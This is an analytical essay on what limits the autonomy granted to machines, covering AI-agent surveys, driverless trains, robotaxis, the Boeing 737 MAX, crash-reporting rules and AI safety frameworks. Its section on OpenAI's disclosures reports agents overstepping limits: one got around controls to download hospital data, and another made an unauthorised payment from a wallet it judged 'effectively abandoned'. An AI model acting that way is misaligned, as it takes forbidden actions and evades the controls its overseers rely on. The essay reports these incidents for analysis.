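| Answer in August 2026 | All 140 respondents | Those with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some changes without human review | 27% | 32% |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 35% | 42% |
| Do not use autonomous agents | 16% | – |
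| Unsure | 2% | 2% |

Fewer than a third of the companies with agents had removed human review, and only for agents or changes they considered low-risk. A company can also drop a plan without withdrawing any permission, so the headline figure could fall by 19 points even if no agent lost any autonomy.

About 118 of the August respondents used autonomous agents. The July survey covered 108 companies in all, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the results. The two surveys drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. If both had been random samples, the 19-point fall would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. The August group also contained more people with the final say over buying AI, 53% compared with 44%,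 though Plumb points out that there was a fall among those buyers too, from 88% to 61%. The August respondents were probably more cautious than the July ones, but the surveys are weaker evidence that companies in general had changed their minds.

Poor tests would be a good reason for caution. In August, 61% of the companies that test agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed their tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. The survey would support the thesis quite well if these failures had made the companies keep human review, but Plumb says that the data do not establish the cause. The July results also fit the thesis badly. That month, 49% reported such a failure, and Renascence describes those companies as moving faster towards removing human review. This may be because companies with many agents see more failures and also have more to gain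 from automating the review.

The June survey is even harder to square with the idea that evidence sets the limit. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that only 5% of 157 companies fully trusted automated testing, but 66% allowed, or were building towards, changes based on such tests alone. (The 66% may not be comparable with the later figures, because it may include companies without agents.) Many of these companies were planning to rely on tests they said they did not yet fully trust, although accepting an imperfect test can be sensible where a mistake would do little harm.

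Other surveys are more reassuring. APMdigest's *Enterprises Are Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point* reports that people still verify 69% of the decisions agents make, and that only 13% of organisations use fully autonomous agents. But "verify" in a survey answer may mean only that someone clicked to approve the decision. Likewise, the VentureBeat survey, in which 42% expected to keep human review, does not distinguish reviewers who rerun the tests from those who approve everything without checking.

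Written policies can be just as misleading about what an agent can access. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a security vendor's survey in which 94% of companies were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7% followed the rule of "least privilege", which means giving each agent access only to what its task requires. The vendor has an interest in finding such gaps, but if the figures are even roughly right, many companies had given their agents more autonomy than they realised.

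### The incidents that OpenAI disclosed

After a July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI set up a public page describing cases in which its agents had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around the controls that had blocked its first request. In another, a model found a funded cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it to make an unauthorised payment. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

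The delays matter for verification because an agent's recent record can leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Of the four June cases that OpenAI published in October, it learned of three only in August or September. Anyone who judged the agents in July by their recent record would have counted those three runs as clean. The rule of three assumes that the tester notices every failure, but the company with the best access to the records took months to notice these. Automated grading did not reliably help. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the task marked some of the responses correct.

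The August survey cannot show whether most of the disclosures changed how much autonomy customers allow, because they came after it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date one group to 16 September, and the four that Forlini described came a month later. News of the July hack may have contributed to the caution in August, but so may many other things.

Customers could also reasonably decide that the cases did not concern them. Kanchwala notes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six September cases arose during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. A bank that uses a released model with narrow permissions faces a different risk. But released models go through the same kind of training, so a careful customer might want evidence that the behaviour did not persist after it.

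The suppliers' reactions are easier to see. OpenAI stopped its models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. Its agents lost some autonomy once there was evidence of danger, as the Patriot system did after the deaths of 2003. But Anthropic announced wider use of auto mode six days after the October disclosures, so one supplier's problems did not stop a competitor from giving its agents more autonomy by default.

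Companies do seem to react when their own agents fail. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers for Sinch, a communications company. The survey found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down at least one agent that dealt with customers. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, and in 16% of cases it was that nobody could work out what had gone wrong.

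The rate was higher, at 81%, among companies with the most developed rules for governing AI, perhaps because they notice more failures or run more agents. The survey also counts a company that withdrew one agent even if it kept twenty others, so it doesn't measure how much autonomy fell overall. But companies that grant autonomy, discover a failure and then take the autonomy back are following a different sequence from the one the thesis describes. In these cases, companies limit autonomy because of evidence that comes from customers after the agent is already at work.

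### Deciding permission separately from capability

Some companies try to set an agent's autonomy before it starts work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a July proposal by staff of the oil company ExxonMobil, rates every agent once for what it is technically able to do and once for what the company allows it to do. Both ratings have five levels. The permission levels are as follows.

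| Level of permission | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Hands on" | Carry out one limited task when someone calls it | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| 2. "Instructions on" | Give advice | Decide and act |
| 3. "Eyes on" | Carry out tasks with several steps | Supervise, and approve or be able to undo actions |
| 4. "Mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
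| 5. "Mind off" | Make and carry out decisions under a policy | Write the policy |

The assessors start with the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could receive. They then judge whether the risk at that level would be acceptable, considering whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who would answer for a failure. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. An agent that is too risky even at level 1 needs a new design. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at levels 1 to 3.

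They describe two systems already in use at the company. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of level 4, since it can diagnose a fault and plan the repair by itself, but it is permitted to operate only at level 3. A badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves important repairs. The company was willing to let the system act at all because people can check its results against the original data and undo its repairs.

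The second system helps engineers who run oil and gas wells and read about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches databases and manuals, interprets drawings and calculates what size of equipment a well needs. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at level 3, which would allow it to act under supervision, but the company keeps it at level 2, where it only gives advice. One reason is that nobody can independently check its outputs against a known right answer. The others are that equipment of the wrong size would be down the well before anyone noticed, and that interpreting the reports often depends on an engineer's judgement.

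This supports the thesis unusually directly, because an institution names the lack of verification as a reason for granting a system less autonomy than it could use. Zheng and colleagues add that particular tasks could move up to level 3 as better ways to check them become available, without any change in the capability rating. But comparing the two systems cannot isolate the effect of verification, because the data system's work is both easier to check and easier to undo. Reversibility alone might explain why that system is given more autonomy. Zheng and colleagues also report no measured outcomes, and neither system has yet received more autonomy because of better evidence.

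The framework has ratings for what the agent can do and what the company lets it do, but not for what the evidence supports. Assessors have to consider the evidence as part of judging whether the risk is acceptable. Two teams could both judge the risk acceptable, one because it had tested the agent thoroughly and the other because nothing had gone wrong so far.

Limiting the oilfield system to giving advice is safer only if the engineers check the advice. Zheng and colleagues argue that a mistake would then be a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch. Engineers responsible for a real well probably read more carefully than paid testers in an artificial project, but a system that is nearly always right gives them the same reason to stop reading. ExxonMobil could use the design of Anthropic's study to test whether its engineers check the advice. It would occasionally insert obviously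 wrong recommendations, prevent anyone from acting on them, and count how many the engineers reject.

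## What other than verification decides how much autonomy is granted?

Passenger trains have run with no staff aboard since 1981, when the Port Island Line opened in Kobe, Japan, according to *Potential Benefits and Obstacles of Implementing Driverless Train Operation* (Powell, Fraszczyk and colleagues, 2016). Fully automatic metros now cover more than 2,300 kilometres worldwide, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a study by RATP Dev, which operates such metros. Yet almost every American transit system still requires an operator on board, according to *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026). Los Angeles has driverless taxis but is still only planning a driverless metro line. A lack of evidence can hardly explain why the taxis came first, since a train on its own track should be easier to automate than a car in traffic,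 and automatic trains have the longer record.

If verification sets the limit, an institution should grant a machine more autonomy once it has better evidence about it. Under the rival explanations, autonomy increases only after a change in the machine itself, the cost of installing it, the workforce's consent, public opinion, or who pays for accidents.

### When the machine falls short

When a machine is not capable enough for more autonomy, further evidence will not help until engineers improve the machine. Washington's Metro trains, for example, drove themselves between stations with an operator aboard until a 2009 collision killed nine people and Metro went back to manual driving. Metro began restoring automatic operation on the Red Line in December 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Metro board votes to automate Red Line fully with driverless trains*.

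By the following April, Red Line trains had overrun their stopping points at stations about 220 times, or roughly twice a day. WTOP's *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (2025) reported that the regional safety commission had advised Metro to postpone its plans for automatic operation. The commission had plenty of evidence, but it was unfavourable. Metro needed to fix the overruns, and counting them for another year would not have helped.

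### What it costs to remove a driver

If cost is the obstacle, we would expect cities to build new lines without drivers but to convert old ones only when their trains and signals wear out, however good the evidence is. This is roughly what has happened. Most of the more than 50 unattended lines that Powell and colleagues listed in 2016 had run that way since they opened. The exceptions were recent conversions, such as Line 1 in Paris in 2011.

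London is the clearest example of cost, rather than verification, limiting autonomy. The city has run driverless trains on the Docklands Light Railway for decades, with an attendant aboard. A leaked report by its transport authority put the capital cost of converting the whole Underground at over £7 billion, or £5.6 billion after savings and extra revenue, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Autonomous London Underground network too costly states leaked TfL report*. In November 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said that the work should go no further. The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground* quotes his view that conversion would be feasible only alongside new trains, signals and platform doors.

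Some of the cost comes from safety requirements. According to the Enfield Dispatch's *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall*, London's deputy mayor for transport said that driverless trains on the deep lines would need trackside walkways and emergency access points, and therefore wider tunnels. This money would mostly make the railway safer to evacuate, and would not pay for better evidence about the existing railway.

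Saving drivers' wages is rarely enough to justify converting a train line to driverless operation. The Conversation's *Costs of Sydney's driverless train conversion outweigh the benefits* gives the example of an Australian line that cost A$500 million to automate. Running it with about 100 drivers, at A$150,000 each, would cost A$15 million a year, while the same A$500 million invested at 5% would earn A$25 million a year.

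Other estimates are more favourable. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, which used data from 23 lines, suggests that running trains unattended can cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%, and two metros put their return on investment at 10% to 15%. UITP, the international public transport association, says that a conversion can pay for itself within a decade if it happens when the old equipment reaches the end of its life, according to the International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*.

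A conversion can also be worthwhile for a region without being attractive to the agency that pays for it. The business case from Washington's transit authority, *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (WMATA, 2026), estimates that fully automating the Red Line would cost $1.8 billion and bring $8 billion in benefits over 30 years. Only about a quarter of the benefits from modernising the line would go to Metro. At that share, Metro would gain about $2 billion, barely more than the cost, so it makes sense that it is seeking federal money. In April 2026 Metro's board considered a resolution backing the eventual automation of the whole system, with $913 million budgeted for the Red Line (WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project*, 2026), and approved the plan.

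### Staff who stay aboard

Workers have their own reasons to resist automation. For example, it weakens their bargaining position, because unattended trains can run during a strike. If workers' power limits how much autonomy trains are given, we would expect crews to stay large where unions are strong, even after other cities have shown that smaller crews can do the job.

New York comes close to this. Most of its subway trains carry both an operator and a conductor, and in 2025 the state legislature passed a bill to require both, with only two votes against. Researchers at New York University then found that only 6% of more than 400 transit lines around the world had two-person crews (NYU Marron Institute, *Research on subway operators influences New York governor*). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill, which the transport workers' union had strongly supported. She objected that it would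 cost up to $10 million a year and limit the benefits of new trains and signals (Progressive Railroading).

The veto kept the law from fixing crew size, but most trains still have two-person crews. A budget watchdog quoted in NYU Marron Institute's *Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways* says one-person crews could save the city more than $440 million a year. Experience with short trains elsewhere may not apply to New York's longest ones, but 94% of lines do without two-person crews, so a general lack of evidence is a poor explanation for why New York keeps them. The case is only indirectly about machine autonomy, since the conductor does not drive.

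Washington's Metro board approved a plan to automate trains, which would replace their operators, over the objection of the local union. The union's president complained that Metro had moved ahead without talking to his members, and Metro's general manager replied that automation "doesn't mean less staff", according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*.

Having a person on board does not always limit the machine's autonomy. Researchers who work with the Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their performance, found that some metros put an attendant on every train even though the line can run unattended. On some of these lines, the attendant is there for customer service and the computer has full control of the train. Passengers may want an attendant on board. In a February 2026 poll of 1,517 transit riders in the New York area, 61% opposed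 fully automated trains, and 86% believed that conductors deter crime and harassment (TWU's *Keep conductors on New York City's subway trains*). A transit workers' union published the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But evidence that a computer drives well would not reassure a passenger who wants a conductor nearby at night.

### Cities that keep robotaxis out

A better safety record should weaken opposition to robotaxis if people are worried about crashes, but it may strengthen opposition if drivers are worried about their jobs, because a robotaxi that works well takes more of their fares.

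*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo operated in ten US cities, but the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions had kept it out of New York. Waymo's cars and published record were the same in every city, while local politics differed. New York could reasonably ask for evidence from its own streets, but that evidence would not address taxi drivers' objection to losing work.

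In Minneapolis, safety and jobs are harder to separate. Some council members wanted a human monitor in the driver's seat of every robotaxi, citing both safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The proposal also required that the monitors earn at least a minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026), which does nothing for road safety. But the safety concern had some basis, because Waymo's published record comes only from places with much milder winters. If the rule were meant only to cover that gap, it could end once Waymo had driven safely through enough snow, but protecting jobs would require keeping it.

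The council passed the ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026). That month, in a similar debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, drivers' unions and other groups warned a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

### Do people demand more safety from machines?

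The public may also demand that machines be safer than the people they replace. An institution that follows public opinion would then refuse a machine even after tests had shown it to be as safe as a person. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises experiments in which matching human safety was far from enough to make self-driving cars acceptable. The reasons it gives include distrust of algorithms and stronger moral outrage when a machine causes the harm.

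*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) found such a double standard in a small survey at a Copenhagen hospital. It asked radiology staff how often people and AI may make mistakes when they assess X-rays for knee arthritis. The 44 respondents in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI, a large effect by the usual convention (r = 0.5). But the analysis left out one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. Including that answer shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

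A much larger study found little difference between the error rates people accept from algorithms and from human experts. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Respondents expected algorithms to get about 20 to 30 decisions in 100 wrong but would accept only 5 to 7. For three of the four kinds of decision, half the respondents answered about algorithms and the other half about human experts. Which of the two they were asked about explained roughly 1% or less of the variation in how many errors they would accept. Respondents under 29 tolerated about four more errors in 100 from algorithms than from experts.

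The German study is better evidence about the general public because it was larger and no participant judged both people and algorithms on the same kind of decision. The Copenhagen staff answered both questions in a row, which encourages comparing the two. But the German questions were about predictions, such as whether someone would repay a loan or commit another crime, and people may feel differently about a machine that can injure them.

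A stricter standard for machines can also be reasonable. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants forgave radiologists for missed cancers much more readily than they forgave AI. Most accepted that people make mistakes but felt that technology should not. Two gave the stronger reason that one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but a faulty AI system could repeat the same mistake across a whole screening programme. Systems with the same average error rate can therefore carry different risks of disaster.

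The incident behind the Copenhagen survey shows more clearly than the survey itself that attitudes can change with little new evidence. The hospital's algorithm misdiagnosed its first patient, and the team members were surprised at how sceptical they became. An earlier validation had already found that the algorithm was wrong 13% of the time, about as often as human readers, so one early mistake told them almost nothing new. Lenskjold and colleagues describe this loss of confidence, but they do not report that anyone withdrew permission to use the algorithm.

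### When somebody agrees to pay

How much autonomy a machine is given may also depend on who pays when it fails. If so, autonomy should increase once someone agrees to pay, even if neither the machine nor the evidence about it has changed.

On 28 May 2026 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover at-fault crashes that happen while its God's Eye system is navigating city streets, the Miami Herald reports. The promise covers only proper use within a year of the car's delivery or a software update, according to The Drive's *BYD Says It Will Assume Responsibility for Self-Driving Crashes* (2026). Tesla, by contrast, blamed the driver after a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system. A jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million anyway, and the company is appealing.

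A maker's promise to pay for crashes can partly substitute for proof of safety, because the promise costs more if the machine is dangerous. Suppose a car drives 5,000 miles a year under the software and an average crash costs $20,000. If the software causes a crash every 100,000 miles, the promise costs the maker $1,000 per car per year. If it causes one every million miles, the promise costs $100. The maker has seen private test data that buyers haven't, so its willingness to pay gives them some evidence about those data. However, money cannot undo a death, and the promise is weaker evidence than the data themselves, since a company may treat the cost as marketing or argue that the driver misused the system.

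Insurers need less proof than regulators, because they can charge for uncertainty instead of having to approve or refuse. Waymo's 183 injury crashes over 271 million miles are enough to estimate its injury crash rate with a typical error of about 7%, but with only three crashes involving serious injury or death, the typical error for the rate of those crashes is about 58%. An insurer could therefore price ordinary injuries fairly precisely, but would want to charge a large margin for the worst cases or cap what it pays. It would also worry that a bad update could make every car in the fleet fail in the same week, since insurance works best when claims are independent. More evidence lowers these margins, so verification makes accepting liability cheaper.

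The law on fault for driverless cars is still patchy. The United States has no federal rule on who is liable when one crashes, though since July 2026 police in California have been able to send notices of traffic violations to the manufacturer (Greenberg Traurig's *Self-driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations*). Waymo accepts liability as the legal operator in every market it serves, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. New York kept Waymo out anyway, so accepting liability does not guarantee permission to operate.

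### Sorting the cases

Verification explains a case well if the autonomy granted matches the evidence. Line 4 of the Paris metro, for example, was automated on strong evidence. The city had run other lines without drivers for years, and driverless trains shared Line 4 with ordinary ones from September 2022 to December 2023 before they took over completely. Even there, the regional transport authority first had to pay for the conversion.

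The other examples are harder to place. Waymo's record is strong for injuries but weaker for deaths, and none of it comes from New York. People who let AI agents run without approving each action often have little evidence that the agent is reliable, but many of the tasks are easy to undo, so they need little evidence. Airliners still need two pilots partly because evidence is missing and partly because current cockpits lack functions that a second pilot provides. Autonomous weapons could one day be placed with New York's robotaxis in the table, because some people would forbid them to kill however accurate they were. Four chosen examples cannot show how common each combination is.

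| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy granted** | Driverless trains on Paris Line 4 | AI agents that run without asking for approval (hard to classify) |
| **Autonomy withheld** | Waymo in New York City (hard to classify) | Airliners with one pilot at the controls (hard to classify) |

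## Who gains from weakening the standard of proof?

When an institution refuses a machine for lack of evidence, the maker can gather more evidence or persuade the institution to ask for less. Persuasion is often much cheaper. In the earlier example, a company had to spend $120,000 on 6,000 failure-free trials to show that its machine failed less than once in 2,000 tasks. If the institution accepted one failure in 200 tasks, 600 failure-free trials costing $12,000 would be enough.

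The weaker standard helps the makers of unreliable machines most. A machine that fails once in 100,000 tasks passes the long test 94% of the time and the short one 99% of the time, so the short test mainly saves its maker money and time. A machine that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 0.25% chance of passing the long test, but a 55% chance of passing the short one. If it passes, its maker can sell a product that it would almost certainly have had to withhold under the long test. Other people may bear much of the harm, as in the model by Catalini, Hui and Wu.

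### Ways to ask for less proof

Only one of the methods below changes the official safety target. The others make it easier for an unsafe machine to appear to meet the target, and outsiders are less likely to notice them.

| Method | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | The machine may fail more often | Relaxed requirements for Garmin's emergency landing system |
| Let the developer check itself | The people who produce the evidence lose money if it is bad | Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX |
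| Collect less data | Failures go unrecorded | The 2025 change to US crash reporting |
| Relabel the use | The machine falls under an easier rule | Tesla's "supervised" label, which avoids the need for a driverless permit |
| Choose an easy test | An unsafe machine would probably pass too | China's 1,000-kilometre road test for driverless cars |

Some of these choices are sensible. Garmin's system takes over when the alternative is a likely crash, and the Chinese test leads only to supervised trials.

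### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had begun selling the more fuel-efficient A320neo. The new aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, so they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle like the older models. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

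In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only when a second type of reading, of the forces on the aircraft, confirmed the first. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second reading and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so the rules allowed it once in 100,000 flight hours. They allowed a "catastrophic" failure only once in a billion hours. If the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a system that depends on it just meets the first limit but fails 10,000 times too often to meet the second. A "catastrophic" rating would therefore have forced Boeing to redesign MCAS.

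The milder rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Boeing kept this assumption even after one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. It also never simulated the false warnings that a broken sensor would set off at the same time, which would make the fault harder to recognise.

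The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who checked compliance on its behalf. This makes sense because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, and the manufacturer's staff know the design best. But Boeing paid these employees, and it had a lot to lose from strict decisions. For example, it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. The FAA staff who decided on training did not know that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those FAA staff, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

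On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia made the flight-control software, MCAS, push the nose down more than 20 times, until the aircraft hit the sea. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after the same kind of failure. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* reports 189 deaths in the first crash and 157 in the second. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

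The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report cited production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, the conflicting loyalties of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. The FAA's safety target stayed strict, but it had little effect because Boeing chose the severity rating that determined which target applied.

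Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating the approval of critical new features. The same law required modern crew-alerting systems in airliners certified after December 2022, but Congress later exempted two versions of the MAX that were not yet certified, in return for other safety improvements.

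From 2019 the FAA also inspected every new MAX itself before delivery. In January 2024 a panel that Boeing had installed without its bolts blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume final inspections in alternate weeks.

### The Pentagon's test office

Armed forces also test their own weapons. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing because it feared that the services were not testing their weapons adequately. The services run most of the tests, while the testing office reviews their plans and results and reports to Congress.

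Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office in May 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

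A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the testing office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes the testing office oversaw also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even with fewer programmes, there were 3.8 per post in January, compared with 3 before the cuts.

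Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. This is the opinion of people whose office had just lost half its posts, and GAO does not link any weapon failure to the cuts. But a smaller office is less likely to discover such failures, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the cuts did no harm.

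### Crashes that companies no longer report

Since 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. It relaxed the rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025). They no longer have to report a driverless car's crash if it causes less than $1,000 of damage and meets none of the other reporting criteria, such as an injury (Automotive Service Association, *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2025). If several companies are responsible for the same car, only one now has to report the crash (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

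Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a system that a driver must supervise just because a car needed towing. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies spend less time on unnecessary process while still improving safety. Dropping duplicate reports supports that claim, since duplicates contain little new information. A scrape that costs $800 to repair also reveals little about deaths, although a series of them might expose a fault in how the car detects its surroundings. The towing change is harder to defend because a crash that disables a car is serious, and whether anyone is hurt may depend on luck.

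By reducing the number of reports, NHTSA also made it harder to notice that a system is getting worse, though it did not allow cars to crash more often. If NHTSA receives 100 reports a month, the number will typically vary by about 10 through chance alone, so a 50% increase stands out clearly. If it receives 16, the number will typically vary by about 4, and a 50% increase could easily be due to chance.

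### How AI companies revised their safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a voluntary framework setting out the tests and safeguards they require before developing or releasing a dangerous model. Each company writes its own standard and can change it. Anthropic has both strengthened and weakened its standard, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
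|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; no tests fixed in advance | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that help states develop weapons |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
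| 3.2, April 2026 | None | An oversight trust can request outside review |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance | The company must disclose that it has redacted something |

The 2024 version loosened some rules that Anthropic had failed to meet in full. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in one area its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic disclosed both lapses and argued that the earlier, shorter interval between evaluations had led to rushed testing. It also removed the fixed safety margin because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support one. If verification limited what AI companies do, we would expect a missing test to delay a model, but in this case Anthropic dropped the requirement.

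The May 2025 change also looks conveniently timed, since it took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model subject to the security rules in question. Anthropic's explanation is that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from outside users getting round its safeguards. That may be right, but the explanation would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it a year earlier.

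The largest change came in February 2026. Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive gave TIME the same argument about competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter objected that Anthropic's employees had never described the original promise as depending on what rivals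 did.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all its rivals have strong safeguards that it has not matched. It makes no such promise if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest, though it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of the decision to stop requiring tests for whether models could spread disinformation. The same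 revision tightened documentation requirements and introduced reports on how well safeguards work.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it seems. Once one company has released a model that helps terrorists, a second such model may add little to the danger, and a third even less. Each company can truthfully say its own contribution is small, although together they have made a dangerous capability widely available. Anthropic's policy allows similar reasoning but requires the board and the oversight trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on it.

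A company that loosens a written promise does not always act less cautiously. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But the pause is voluntary, so the company can end it whenever it likes.

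### Anthropic's draft bill

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models, but the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, includes licensing. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a federal official would have licensed and overseen the evaluators under a House draft from June.

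Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The fee rule does not prevent this, because companies might not rehire a strict evaluator.

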